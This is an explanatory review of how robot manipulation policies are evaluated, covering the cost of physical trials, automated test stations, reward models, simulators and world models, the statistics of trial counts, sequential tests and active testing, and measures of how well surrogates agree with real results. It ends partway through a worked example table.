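# Estimating the safety and performance of robots with surrogate rewards and simulators

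## Why physical robot trials are slow and costly, and what can stand in for them

Robot evaluation measures how often a robot completes the tasks people give it, and how often it breaks, spills or hits something while trying. It usually tests a policy, the program that turns what the robot sees and the instruction it receives into movements. Policies are now mostly neural networks. The most trusted evidence comes from running the policy on a physical robot. Such trials are slow and need people, so researchers have developed surrogates, cheaper measurements that replace some physical trials. A surrogate may be a physics simulator, a neural network that generates the video a robot's cameras would record, or a learned model that scores recordings.

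A rollout is one complete attempt at a task by a policy, and a physical trial is a rollout on a real robot. Each trial has an outcome between 0 and 1: 1 for success, 0 for failure and, on some scales, a fraction for a task half done. The success rate is the share of trials that succeed. An evaluator would like to know the average outcome over all the situations the robot might meet, which Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, define in essence as

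μ = E[Y(X)]

Here X is a random situation from the range of interest (an object, its position, the lighting and the instruction), Y(X) is the outcome of running the policy in it, and E is the average over all such situations. Since nobody can run them all, the evaluator runs n trials and estimates μ by averaging the n outcomes. Badithela and colleagues report that n is about 20 to 40 in most studies, which is often too few to tell whether one policy is better than another.

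### One trial, step by step

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the full protocol for a simple task, putting a towel into a basket. The robot is a Franka, a research arm with seven joints, at a table in an office in Shenzhen. An operator stands the basket upright with its opening unobstructed and lays the towel on the table outside it, within the arm's reach. The arm receives the instruction and has 20 seconds to act while the operator watches, ready to stop it. The operator then gives one point for each stage the arm reached: lifting the towel, bringing it to the basket, getting part of it in, and letting go with the whole towel inside. Only the last stage counts as success. The operator then takes the towel out and arranges the scene again for the next trial, and each policy gets 25 trials. LingBot-VLA v2, one of the five policies tested, succeeded in 9 of its 25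 trials but earned 80% of the points, so counting only successes would have missed much of what it could do.

Setting up the scene for a trial takes care because learned policies react to changes that a person would hardly notice. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, describe a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After the laboratory was reorganised, the same policy failed all eight trials from the same starting arrangements of the shirt. They advise evaluators to line up every scene against an overlaid image or marks on the table, run competing policies within one session, and alternate them in an order the evaluator does not know. Trials take longer with these precautions, but the results are more trustworthy.

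In a physical trial, the robot moves in real time. Time limits in *RoboColosseum* range from 20 seconds for the towel task to 150 seconds for household chores by a walking humanoid. A programmer can start a thousand copies of a simulation at once, but running two physical trials at once takes a second robot, a second table and usually a second person.

Somebody has to stand by throughout a physical trial, since a bad policy drives real motors. In tests on a two-armed robot, Nguyen and colleagues stopped evaluating LingBot-VLA v2 for safety after one attempt at putting a cup into a drawer, and stopped evaluating GR00T N1.7, a policy from Nvidia, after nine attempts at taking a bowl out of a microwave. They scored the remaining trials as zeros. This is a reasonable convention for a table of success rates, but stopping early ends the measurement just as it starts to show how often the policy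 would do damage. A 0% in the table may mean 25 harmless failures or a single attempt that was unsafe enough to end the evaluation.

Scoring a trial also requires judgment. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit et al.) describes a robot that poured ice into a sink, hesitated, set the cup on the table and tipped it over. Two co-authors who watched called the attempt a failure, and a third called it a success. The paper therefore recommends that someone other than the evaluator write down the success criteria before the first trial.

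*AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) reports that comparing OpenVLA, a well-known policy, with its rivals took more than 2,500 rollouts on four robot set-ups at three institutions, and more than 100 hours of human labour to reset scenes, run the policies and record results. That is roughly two and a half minutes of labour per rollout. The tasks differ, but the towel task allows the arm only 20 seconds of movement, which suggests that much of the labour goes into work before and after the robot moves. These figures also leave out the trials that developers ran while they were still building the policy, which may have multiplied the total several times over.

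### Why general-purpose policies need more trials

A few dozen rollouts run by hand are enough to test a policy that does only one task. But most policies in recent evaluations are vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a one-sentence instruction into movements. Any instruction that makes sense for the scene in front of the robot is a possible test, and each has its own range of objects, positions, lighting and clutter.

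The *RoboColosseum* results suggest that evaluators can't save much of this work by using a policy's success at one instruction to predict its success at another. On the same Franka arm, the policy LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in all 25 trials but never got a marker into a pen holder. Another policy, MolmoAct2, never opened the drawer but placed the marker in 22 of 25 trials. Both had learned each task from the same 100 human demonstrations. The rankings of the five policies also differed between robots. Across four types of robot, each with its own five tasks, agreement between the rankings was 0.24, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no agreement.

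Each combination of policy, task and conditions needs its own trials. Testing five policies on 20 tasks, with 25 trials per pairing, takes 2,500 rollouts and covers only one location for each task. Repeating the rollouts under a second kind of lighting would take another 2,500.

### Making the physical trial cheaper

Zhou and colleagues built AutoEval to remove most of the human labour while keeping the real robot. At each station, the policy under test runs for a fixed number of steps, and a classifier then determines from the camera image whether, for example, the drawer is open. A second policy resets the scene by undoing what the first one did, and the cycle repeats. Software keeps the arm inside a safe region, restarts motors that fail, and messages a person on call if repeated resets do not work. Setting up a new station takes one to three hours of human effort, most of it spent on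 about 100 demonstrations of the reset. The classifier needs about 1,000 example images, which an operator can collect in under ten minutes.

In a 24-hour run with a drawer, one AutoEval station completed about 850 rollouts and needed human help three times. At a minute each, these interventions took three minutes of human time, compared with an estimated 16 hours to do the same work by hand. Across six policies and five tasks, the success rates AutoEval measured had an average correlation of 0.94 with those measured by human evaluators, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

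Automation saves only labour. The station worked slightly more slowly than a human evaluator, and after about eight hours the motors of its inexpensive arm overheated and the scores began to drift, so the team now rests the arm for 20 minutes every six hours. When Zhou and colleagues closely inspected 50 trials with a toy eggplant, they found three in which the reset had failed and the classifier had wrongly recorded a success. Each new task needs a new classifier and usually a new reset policy, trials are scored only as pass or fail, and the stations cannot vary lighting, camera angle or clutter in a controlled way. Room-sized tasks for mobile robots are even harder to reset.

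Some testers avoid resets by choosing a task that needs none, though few household tasks qualify. The public website armnet, which runs 20 rollouts of a visitor's policy on a real two-armed robot, uses a panel of buttons that spring back after each press. Instruments in the panel register success.

AutoEval repeats a handful of scenes many times. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch et al., 2025) instead aims for variety, and drops the fixed tasks and central robot fleets that earlier benchmarks relied on. Evaluators at seven academic institutions use the same type of robot but choose their own tasks, objects and surroundings. The system picks policies at random and hides their names. The evaluator runs them one after another in closely matched scenes, scores each from 0 to 100, says which of two rollouts was better and briefly explains why. The ranking from 612 such comparisons was closer to the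 result of an exhaustive test than the ranking from conventional testing at a single site. But a person still has to set up, watch and score every rollout, and because tasks and scenes change between comparisons, it is hard to isolate the effect of any single factor, such as lighting.

A network of this kind also depends on students and volunteers who have other work to do. RoboColosseum, which Nguyen and colleagues presented in November 2026, instead employs up to 30 full-time operators and uses more than 100 robots in the United States, the United Kingdom, Singapore, Malaysia and China. Its founding members are a laboratory at the National University of Singapore, the Singapore Embodied AI Centre and the companies Hugging Face and BitRobot, and it has pledged 10,000 hours of free testing to academic laboratories and partners. In 41 days, its operators carried out 5,699 blind comparisons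 at 124 sites, including offices, homes, food courts and factories. They tested five vision-language-action models and three general AI models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7) that steered the robots by issuing one movement command at a time.

At two rollouts per comparison, the whole network ran about 280 a day, not counting the separate 20-task test. One AutoEval station ran three times as many with a single drawer. Much of that difference comes from variety, since every comparison in RoboColosseum used a different task. Even with all these rollouts, some rankings remained uncertain. When Nguyen and colleagues randomly split the sites into two halves and ranked the systems separately in each, the rankings agreed on about 85% of pairs for the Franka and the two-armed robot, but on only 59% for the SO-101, a low-cost arm, where chance would give 50%. Most of the labour went into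 recording failures, since no system succeeded in more than 13% of its attempts at any kind of manipulation.

### Replacing the judge or the robot

In a physical trial, the robot attempts a task, and then a person scores the attempt. A surrogate can replace either step, and the savings depend on which one it replaces.

A learned model can replace the human judge by scoring the video of a rollout. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, define an embodied reward model as a function that takes the sequence of camera images and the written instruction and returns a score for each moment, such as for progress, quality of execution or safety. Adding up these scores gives a total for the rollout. A score used in place of a person's verdict is called a surrogate reward. AutoEval's classifier is a narrow example because it covers only one question about one scene. General reward models are meant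 to judge any task from its description.

The idea comes from language models, whose developers train reward models on human preferences and use them where no simple rule can check an answer. Tian and colleagues see the same need in robotics, where a robot may fold a napkin but tear it in the process, and they name the cost of human evaluation as one reason for the growing demand for reward models. In their tests, three current reward models gave too much credit to behaviour that human evaluators rejected. Even with an accurate reward model, a physical trial would still require robot time, a reset and a person at the stop button. The model would help most with existing recordings, which it could score again whenever the criteria change.

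Running the policy in a physics simulator removes the need for a robot. The simulator computes how the arm and the objects move and collide, and draws the images that the cameras would have seen. The policy acts on these images as it would on a real table. Nothing can break, resets are instant, and many copies can run in parallel. Preparing the simulation takes work, however, because somebody has to model each scene and match its appearance, friction and weights to the real one. Cloth and liquids are especially hard to imitate, and Zhou and colleagues had to leave their cloth-folding task out of a comparison with simulation because the simulator did not support soft objects. More recent platforms do support them. *RoboColiseum* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a simulation project with nearly the same name as the robot network, includes cloth handling and reports a correlation of 0.97 between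 simulated and real scores over 22 pairings of robot and task.

A world model replaces the simulator's equations with a neural network trained on video to predict what the cameras will show after a given action. It can start from a photograph or a text description, so the evaluator has much less modelling to do. However, Badithela and colleagues warn that such models still hallucinate and often get the physics wrong.

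Rollouts from a simulator or a world model still have to be scored. In a simulator, a few lines of code can do this, because the program tracks where every object is and can check whether the towel is in the basket. The code will miss any failure its author didn't think to check for, such as a cup that tips over at the end. A world model produces only video, so a person or a reward model has to score it. With a reward model, producing the estimate takes no physical trials or human scoring. But the estimate contains the errors of both the world model and the reward model, and measuring those errors requires physical trials.

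## Deciding how many physical trials to run, which ones, and when to stop

How many physical trials an evaluator needs depends on what they want to know. They may want to know a policy's average success rate, how much of a task it usually completes, whether it is better than another policy, how much its performance drops when the objects or lighting change, or how often it does harm. Twenty trials can answer some of these questions but reveal little about others. The evaluator should choose the question before the first trial, because choosing afterwards would let them pick whichever number looks best.

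### What a yes/no score hides, and what a graded score costs

Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested policies that made two robot arms pick up spatulas, flip a pancake and serve it on a plate. One policy succeeded in only 4 of 23 attempts, but it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time. Most attempts failed when it then tried to lift the pancake. Policies with similar success rates can also fail in different ways. Two policies for putting an energy bar on a tray succeeded in 13 and 14 of 20 attempts. When the first failed, it had usually not grasped the bar or had dropped it, while the second always picked up the bar but sometimes left it in the wrong place. Collisions with other objects didn't count as failures, so neither success rate shows how often an arm hit something.

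A rubric records more detail than a success rate. It is a list of yes/no questions that the evaluator answers while watching, such as whether the robot grasped the apple and whether it dropped it. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, from the Toyota Research Institute (TRI LBM Team, 2025), used such answers to compute a progress score, the fraction of listed milestones the robot reached. It compared policies first trained on hundreds of tasks with policies trained on a single task, on five long physical tasks such as slicing an apple and fitting a bicycle rotor. With 50 trials per policy and task, success rates distinguished the two kinds of policy on two tasks, and progress scores did so on four.

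The extra detail takes work, because somebody has to write a rubric for each task and the evaluator has to fill it in during every trial. It also adds some error. When a second group at Toyota rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 rollouts, it disagreed with 2.31% of the verdicts on success and 6.25% of the answers to rubric questions. Equal credit for every milestone also makes picking up the knife worth as much as cutting the apple. A policy can therefore get a higher progress score by getting further in its failed attempts, even if it finishes the task less often. Developers need the progress score to find the weak step, but the success rate is still the right measure for a buyer who wants sliced apples.

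### How many trials each question takes

Suppose a policy succeeds in 16 of 20 trials. The observed rate is 80%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. A confidence interval is a range computed so that it contains the true value in a stated share of repeated experiments. A policy whose true success rate was at the lower end would have a 2.5% chance of 16 or more successes, and one at the upper end would have a 2.5% chance of 16 or fewer.

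Many evaluators use the Wilson interval, an approximation that is easier to calculate. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, gives its two ends as

[2np̂ + z² ± z√(4np̂(1 − p̂) + z²)] / [2(n + z²)]

where n is the number of trials, p̂ is the observed success rate and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 16 successes in 20, it gives 58% to 92%. Unlike cruder approximations, it never leaves the range from 0 to 100%, and it doesn't shrink to a single point when every trial succeeds.

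*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) gives the confidence interval as roughly the observed success rate plus or minus 1/√n, for success rates between 25% and 75% and at least 36 trials. A hundred trials therefore give a margin of about 10 percentage points either way, and halving that margin takes four hundred.

Most studies run few physical trials. Abuelsamen surveyed 113 methods for controlling robot hands with several fingers. Of the 89 teams that tested on a real robot, 19 didn't report how many trials they ran. Among papers that gave the number of trials per task or condition, the most common number was 10 and the median was 15. Eight successes in 10 trials give an exact 95% confidence interval of 44% to 97% for the success rate.

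Comparing two policies takes more trials, because both success rates are uncertain. If one policy succeeds in 12 of 20 trials and another in 16, the gap is 20 points, but a standard test would find a gap at least that large about one time in six between equally good policies. To plan a comparison, the evaluator chooses the smallest gap worth detecting and the power, which is the chance of detecting that gap if it exists. With 5% significance and 80% power, the number of trials per policy is about

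n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two true success rates and p̄ is their average. Telling 70% from 80% takes about 293 trials per policy. The squared gap in the denominator drives the cost, so telling 50% from 80% takes only 39.

Evaluators need a different calculation for harm, because they hope to see none. If a failure has probability p in each trial, the chance of n trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1%, this chance falls just below 5% at 299 trials, so an evaluator who sees no failures in that many trials can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n after n trials without a failure. If there is one failure, supporting the same 1% claim takes 473 trials. A perfect score on a short test supports only a weak claim. For example,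 LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in all 25 of its trials in RoboColosseum, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 11% at 95% confidence.

The time per trial varies with the task. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, needed about one minute for simple table-top tasks, including setting up the next scene. The large OpenVLA comparison described earlier took about two and a half minutes of labour per rollout. At those two speeds, the questions above cost:

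| Question | Physical trials | Hours at 1 minute | Hours at 2.5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One success rate, to within about 10 points | 100 | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| 50% or 80%? (two policies) | 78 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| 60% or 80%? (two policies) | 164 | 2.7 | 6.8 |
| 70% or 80%? (two policies) | 586 | 9.8 | 24.4 |
| Failure rate below 1%, none seen | 299 | 5.0 | 12.5 |
| Failure rate below 0.1%, none seen | 2,995 | 49.9 | 124.8 |

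Each row covers one task under one set of conditions. Repeating the 70% or 80% comparison separately on 20 tasks would take about 490 hours at the slower speed. Most laboratories cannot run enough physical trials to measure rates of harm far below 1%, so estimating those rates requires the methods in a later section.

Estimating an average score over many tasks takes fewer trials per task than estimating the score on each one. In *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026), researchers ran an agent built on the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next 50 times on each of 54 task variants, for an overall score of 34.59. They then randomly drew six of the 50 rollouts per variant, 10,000 times. In 95% of the draws, the overall score from the 324 rollouts was between 30.65 and 38.51. Six rollouts would give a very rough estimate for any single variant, and the range applies only to these 54 variants.

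### Which scenes to run, and in what order

These formulas assume that each trial is an independent draw from the situations the evaluator cares about, but laboratory trials often are not. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies on five starting arrangements of the shirt, five times each. The policies scored 72% and 80%, but both always succeeded on three of the arrangements and mostly failed on a fourth. Swapping one arrangement for another could have moved either score by more than the 8-point gap between them. The 25 trials per policy provide much less information about a sixth arrangement than about the five tested. An evaluator who wants the average over many arrangements learns more by trying 25 of them once each.

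Repeating the same scenes does help in a comparison, provided both policies face them. The TRI LBM Team combined the precautions described earlier, matched scenes and a blind, mixed running order, by grouping its physical trials into bundles. Each bundle had one starting scene, and every policy ran in it once. A change in the light during the afternoon would therefore affect all the policies. Matching also removes some noise from the comparison, because a hard scene lowers both scores and its effect partly cancels out of the difference.

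Task difficulty matters too. Two policies that both succeed almost always or almost never get similar scores even if one is better, so the Toyota team aimed for tasks with success rates around 50%. The absolute rates depend partly on that choice, so they are not a forecast of how the robot would do in a kitchen.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that the people who recorded the training demonstrations not run the evaluation, since they know how to arrange a scene so that the robot does well. They also recommend reporting the number of trials rather than just a percentage, when and in how many sessions the trials took place, whether the test scenes resembled the training scenes, and how the robot failed. The Toyota team notes that its intervals describe only one trained network. Training again by the same recipe could produce a network with a different success rate, so showing that one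 training method beats another requires several training runs as well as many trials.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence allows

Fixing the number of trials in advance can waste some of them. If one policy is far better, the gap may be obvious after 15 of 50 planned trials. An ordinary significance test limits false alarms to 5%, meaning that it names a winner between two equally good policies one time in twenty, but this limit holds only if the evaluator tests the data once. An evaluator who tests repeatedly and stops at the first significant result gives chance more opportunities to produce one. Testing at five evenly spaced points raises the false-alarm rate to about 14%, and testing at ten raises it to about 19%. Running 50 trials, finding no significant difference and adding 20 more before testing again also raises the rate.

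A sequential test accounts in advance for checking the results repeatedly. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues built one called STEP for yes/no outcomes. The evaluator sets the acceptable false-alarm rate, say 5%, and the maximum number of trials per policy, say 50. STEP spreads the 5% evenly over the 50 steps, so after 10 steps it has used one percentage point.

Before the first trial, a computer lists every possible pair of success counts at each step, such as three for the old policy and nine for the new one after 10 trials each. It calculates how likely each pair would be if the policies were equally good, leaving out sequences that would already have ended the test. It then marks as many pairs as possible with "stop, the new policy is better", while keeping the probability that equally good policies reach a marked pair within the risk allowed up to that step. A mirror-image set of pairs is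 marked for stopping because the old policy is better. During the experiment, the evaluator just looks up the current counts after each policy runs another trial. If no marked pair comes up by trial 50, the comparison ends undecided.

Snyder, Hancock and colleagues applied STEP to a two-armed robot folding a red towel. An early version of the policy succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and a later version in 92%. STEP would have stopped after 19 trials per policy. Allowing up to 500 trials instead of 50 would have delayed the decision only to trial 23, so a high maximum adds few trials when the gap is wide. STEP can also compare one policy under two conditions. A policy for wiping up a spill succeeded in 80% of trials with a familiar towel and mug and in 28% with unfamiliar ones. With a maximum of 50, eight trials per condition were enough to establish the drop.

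Small differences in success rate still take many trials to confirm. On a task of putting a carrot on a plate, the policy Octo succeeded in 68% of 100 trials, and in 59% of another 100 when distracting objects were more common. Neither STEP nor the two older sequential methods could confirm a difference. If those were the true rates, confirming it would take a maximum of about 500 trials per condition, close to the planning formula's estimate of about 450 for a fixed test. In three simulated comparisons, STEP finished after a total of 392 rollouts per policy, against 554 and 578 for the older sequential methods and 1,500 for the fixed plan. The reported 32% saving is relative to other sequential methods, and the saving over a fixed plan can be much larger.

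STEP handles only success and failure. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, therefore developed N-SCORE, which accepts any score between 0 and 1. It works like a series of bets that the new policy will do better. The evidence X starts at 1, and after each pair of trials it becomes

Xₙ₊₁ = [1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)] Xₙ

where r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old policies and ξ, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet. The program may adjust ξ from earlier results but must fix it before seeing the next pair. The evaluator stops and declares the new policy better when X reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable false-alarm rate. For 5%, the threshold is 20. If ξ stayed at 0.5 and the new policy beat the old one by 0.8 to 0.4 every time, X would grow by 20% per pair and pass 20 at the 17th.

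When the new policy is no better, r₁ − r₀ averages zero or less, so the bets make no profit on average and X has no tendency to grow. By Ville's inequality, X then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 and causing a false alarm, however often the evaluator looks. A declared winner may still have less than a 95% chance of being better, because that chance also depends on how often new policies are real improvements.

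Snyder, Badithela and colleagues replayed the Toyota team's results to see when each test would have stopped. The original plan used 500 physical trials across five tasks. STEP, applied to success rates, would have needed 376, and N-SCORE, applied to progress scores, would have needed 286, or 43% fewer than planned. In simulation, where the plan was 2,000 rollouts, STEP needed 1,280 and N-SCORE 598, which gives Snyder and colleagues their headline reduction of up to 70%. Much of the gain comes from the richer score rather than from N-SCORE itself, since an older method called WSR needed only 260 physical trials with the same progress scores. N-SCORE did better than WSR on the harder problem of ranking four policies from RoboArena's continuous scores. It separated all four in 1,419 trials, while WSR used 1,881 and still could not separate two of them.

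A test that can stop early tends to stop when results happen to favour the winner, so the observed gap overstates the true gap on average, and the ordinary confidence interval no longer applies. An evaluator who needs an accurate success rate should continue to a planned number of trials. They should also choose beforehand whether to test success or progress, because running both tests and reporting whichever finishes first gives a false alarm two chances to occur. Comparing several policies also makes a false alarm more likely. Five policies make ten pairs, and to keep the overall rate at 5%, the Toyota team's rule would test each pair at 0.5%. A short test also provides little evidence about safety. Nineteen towel trials without an accident would still be consistent with an accident rate of nearly 15%.

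### Letting earlier results pick the next trial

Sequential tests reduce the number of trials by stopping early, and active testing does so by choosing more informative ones. If a policy has picked up a block at ten neighbouring positions, we will probably learn little from an eleventh trial between them, but we may learn a lot from one at the far edge of the table.

The evaluator starts with a few trials and fits a statistical model that predicts the outcomes of trials not yet run and estimates how uncertain those predictions are. A program scores every possible next trial by how much it should reduce that uncertainty. The evaluator runs the trial with the best score, and the program refits the model with the new result. They repeat this cycle until the budget runs out.

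*Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* (Anwar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to fill in a grid of policies and tasks. A small neural network receives a label for the policy and a numerical summary of the task's written description, with extra weight on the verb. It predicts a success probability or a range of scores. To measure uncertainty, the program runs the network ten times with different parts randomly switched off. The expected information from a trial is the uncertainty of the averaged prediction minus the average uncertainty of the ten separate predictions. If all ten versions predict a 50% chance of success, the expected information is zero, because the outcome cannot distinguish between them. If five predict 10% and five predict 90%, it is about 0.53 bits, because the outcome would be evidence for which group is closer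 to the truth.

Changing tasks takes time, so Anwar and colleagues divide the expected information by 1 + λc, where c is the penalty for switching from the current task and λ is the weight on that penalty. With λ at 1 and c at 3, the 0.53 bits fall to 0.13, so a less informative trial on the current task may be the better choice. The procedure first runs every policy three times on one random task. It then repeatedly picks a policy and a task, runs that pair three times and updates the model, with one pick in ten made at random.

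The team tested this on four sets of existing results, two from real robots and two from simulation, each with 4 to 11 policies and 29 to 81 tasks. Choosing trials by expected information generally gave better estimates of average performance than choosing them at random, for the same experimental effort. It was only marginally better than random in most cases at estimating the full spread of outcomes. Task descriptions improved the predictions, but even an ideal label for each policy, learned from the complete results, was not clearly better than a random one.

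Such savings depend on success at one task helping to predict success at another, but the drawer and marker results from RoboColosseum show that it does not always help.

Liao and colleagues studied variation within a task on a real robot. They trained the vision-language-action model π₀ for three tabletop tasks and varied the object's position on an 11-by-11 grid, the table height and the camera position. For ground truth, they ran every combination the arm could reach, which took 2,331 trials and about 39 hours. They then replayed the results as if an evaluator could run only 100 trials per task, starting with 30 chosen at random.

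Active testing typically matched the best accuracy of random testing with 20 to 40 fewer trials. When Liao and colleagues also scored the model's uncertainty estimates, active testing saved 50 to 65 trials. Its results were also more consistent across repeated runs, which matters to an evaluator who will test only once. But some variants of active testing did no better than random testing. The best variant predicted outcomes with a group of neural networks, while the random baseline used a different kind of model, so part of its advantage may come from the predictor rather than the choice of trials. The study also measured savings in trials rather than time, and rearranging the room for each new table height or camera position could offset some of those savings. Each combination ran only once, so chance also affected the reference results.

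### Why a plain average misleads after active testing

Active testing oversamples some situations, which biases the raw success rate. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of easy scenes and 30% of hard ones, and both are equally common in use. Its true average success rate is 60%. If the evaluator runs 20 trials in easy scenes and 80 in hard ones, the expected number of successes is 18 + 24 = 42, giving a rate of 42%. Running more trials in the same proportions would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the bias.

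The usual correction weights each trial by how common its scene is in use, divided by how likely the program was to choose it:

μ̂ = (1/n) Σ [p(xₜ) / qₜ(xₜ)] yₜ

Here yₜ is the outcome of trial t, p(xₜ) is the share of its scene in real use, and qₜ(xₜ) is the probability that the program would choose that scene, given the data it had by then. If the program in the example picked easy scenes with probability 0.2 and hard ones with probability 0.8, each easy trial gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each hard trial gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The estimate is then (2.5 × 18 + 0.625 × 24)/100 = 60%.

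The correction works only if every scene had some chance of selection. A program that always picks the top-scoring trial gives all the others a probability of zero, and no weight can make up for scenes it could never have picked. Anwar and colleagues pick one trial in ten at random, which would avoid this problem, but the estimate would then depend almost entirely on those few random picks. In one of their grids, with 500 pairings of policy and task, a randomly picked pairing would usually get a weight of about 10, while a top-scoring one would get about 0.002.

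Both studies instead estimate performance from the fitted model, which predicts an outcome for every cell of the grid. Averaging those predictions weights each scene correctly, but any error in the model carries over into the average. This was a reasonable tradeoff for Liao and colleagues, who cared more about mapping where the policy fails than about getting a single number. An evaluator who needs both can correct the model's average using its weighted errors on the trials that were run. A similar correction uses simulated results to reduce the noise in a small set of physical results.

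The simplest safeguard is to choose some trials at random and average their results separately. Each of Liao and colleagues' runs began with 30 random trials, which alone would give an unbiased estimate of the success rate, though only to within about 18 percentage points. Random trials are also useful for comparing policies, because STEP and N-SCORE assume that scenes are drawn independently from the range of interest. Scenes that a program has picked for their difficulty violate that assumption.

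## Checking that a surrogate agrees with physical trials

A surrogate's scores are useful only if they agree with the physical results. Evaluators check this with paired trials, running the same policy from the same starting scene once on the robot and once in the simulator or world model. For a reward model, they compare its score with a person's verdict on the same recording. The standard for good agreement depends on what the user wants from the surrogate.

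### Order, rate, verdict and reason

A developer choosing between versions of a policy needs the surrogate to rank them correctly. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) presents SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for two common robot set-ups, built to rank policies rather than to reproduce real success rates exactly. A buyer who wants to know how often the robot will succeed needs an accurate success rate. An engineer who wants to know whether it will drop a particular cup needs a correct prediction for that scene, and needs the correct cause of any failure in order to fix it.

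A surrogate can be good at one of these and bad at another. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a Google DeepMind team ran eight versions of a policy in a video world model, which ranked them accurately but predicted success rates that were too low. A surrogate can also get the success rate right while misjudging many individual scenes, if its false successes and false failures cancel out. It can even judge a scene correctly for the wrong reason, as when a simulated cup slips because the friction is too low but the real one falls because the arm hits it. In *GigaWorld-1* (2026), Ma, Wang and colleagues therefore graded world-model rollouts on both outcome and realism. A rollout with the right outcome gets 3 points if the motion is realistic and 2 if it is flawed. A rollout with the wrong outcome gets 1 point if the video is stable and 0 otherwise.

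*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested whether policies show the same weaknesses in simulators as on a real robot. It ran five policies on a real robot and in three simulators while varying the scene's appearance, its layout, the wording of the instruction and the objects. It scored each kind of change from 0 for the one that hurt a policy least to 1 for the one that hurt it most. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects averaged 1.0 and new layouts 0.68. In the simulator VLA-Arena, unfamiliar objects averaged only 0.30 and new layouts 1.0. VLA-Arena still ranked all five policies correctly under reworded instructions. A developer could have used it to pick the right policy for that condition, then worked on handling new layouts when unfamiliar objects were the bigger problem on the real robot.

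### Four measures and a worked example

Let Rᵢ be the real success rate of policy i, Sᵢ the surrogate's rate for it, and N the number of policies. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the points (Sᵢ, Rᵢ) follow a rising straight line:

r = Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)(Rᵢ − R̄) / √[Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)² × Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)²]

where S̄ and R̄ are the averages. It runs from −1 to 1. Halving every prediction or adding 0.3 to all of them leaves it unchanged, so it contains no information about whether the rates are right.

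The Spearman correlation compares only the two rankings. If dᵢ is the difference between policy i's ranks and there are no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [N(N² − 1)]

*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of a world model for surgical robots, reports the mean error, (1/N)Σ(Sᵢ − Rᵢ), alongside the correlation. The mean error shows whether the surrogate's scores are too high or too low on average. Because errors in opposite directions cancel, evaluators should also report the average size of the errors.

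Li and colleagues introduced a fourth measure because Spearman's penalty for swapping two policies is the same whether their real rates differ by one point or by fifty. Small real differences are often noise, and swapping such policies costs little. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) weighs each swap by the real gap:

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × 1[the surrogate orders i and j wrongly]

The bracket equals 1 when the surrogate's order for the two policies differs from the real one, and 0 otherwise. Each policy contributes the largest real performance gap among its pairs that the surrogate puts in the wrong order, and a perfect score is 0.

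Suppose three policies have these rates:

| Policy | Real rate | Predicted rate | Error | Largest rank violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

The Pearson correlation is 0.84 and the MMRV is (0 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.07. Both look good, and the surrogate picks the best policy, but its predictions are 0.33 too low on average. A buyer would conclude that policy A fails half the time when it fails one time in ten. The Spearman correlation is only 0.5 because the surrogate ranks two policies in the wrong order, although they are just 10 points apart.

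The MMRV also limits how much a user can lose by choosing the policy that the surrogate ranks first. If that choice is wrong, the chosen policy and the best one each have a violation at least as large as the loss, so the loss on a task is at most N/2 times the MMRV, provided the surrogate has no tie for first place. In the example, that is 1.5 × 0.067, or 10 points. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) derives this limit and a much weaker one for correlations. None of the 51 correlations that Viola collected from eleven robot-evaluation papers guarantees a choice within five points of the best policy on each task. Even the highest, 0.995, allows a loss of 14.4 points. These limits are worst cases over every surrogate that could have produced the same number, and typical losses are much smaller.

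### Agreement across policies and agreement across trials

The measures above compare average scores, one pair of numbers per policy. This is correlation across policies. Correlation across trials instead takes one policy and asks whether the surrogate succeeds in the same scenes as the robot. In this constructed example, each of three policies attempts 100 scenes, once physically and once in a simulator:

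| Policy | Both succeed | Only the robot succeeds | Only the simulator succeeds | Both fail | Real rate | Simulated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 80% | 80% |
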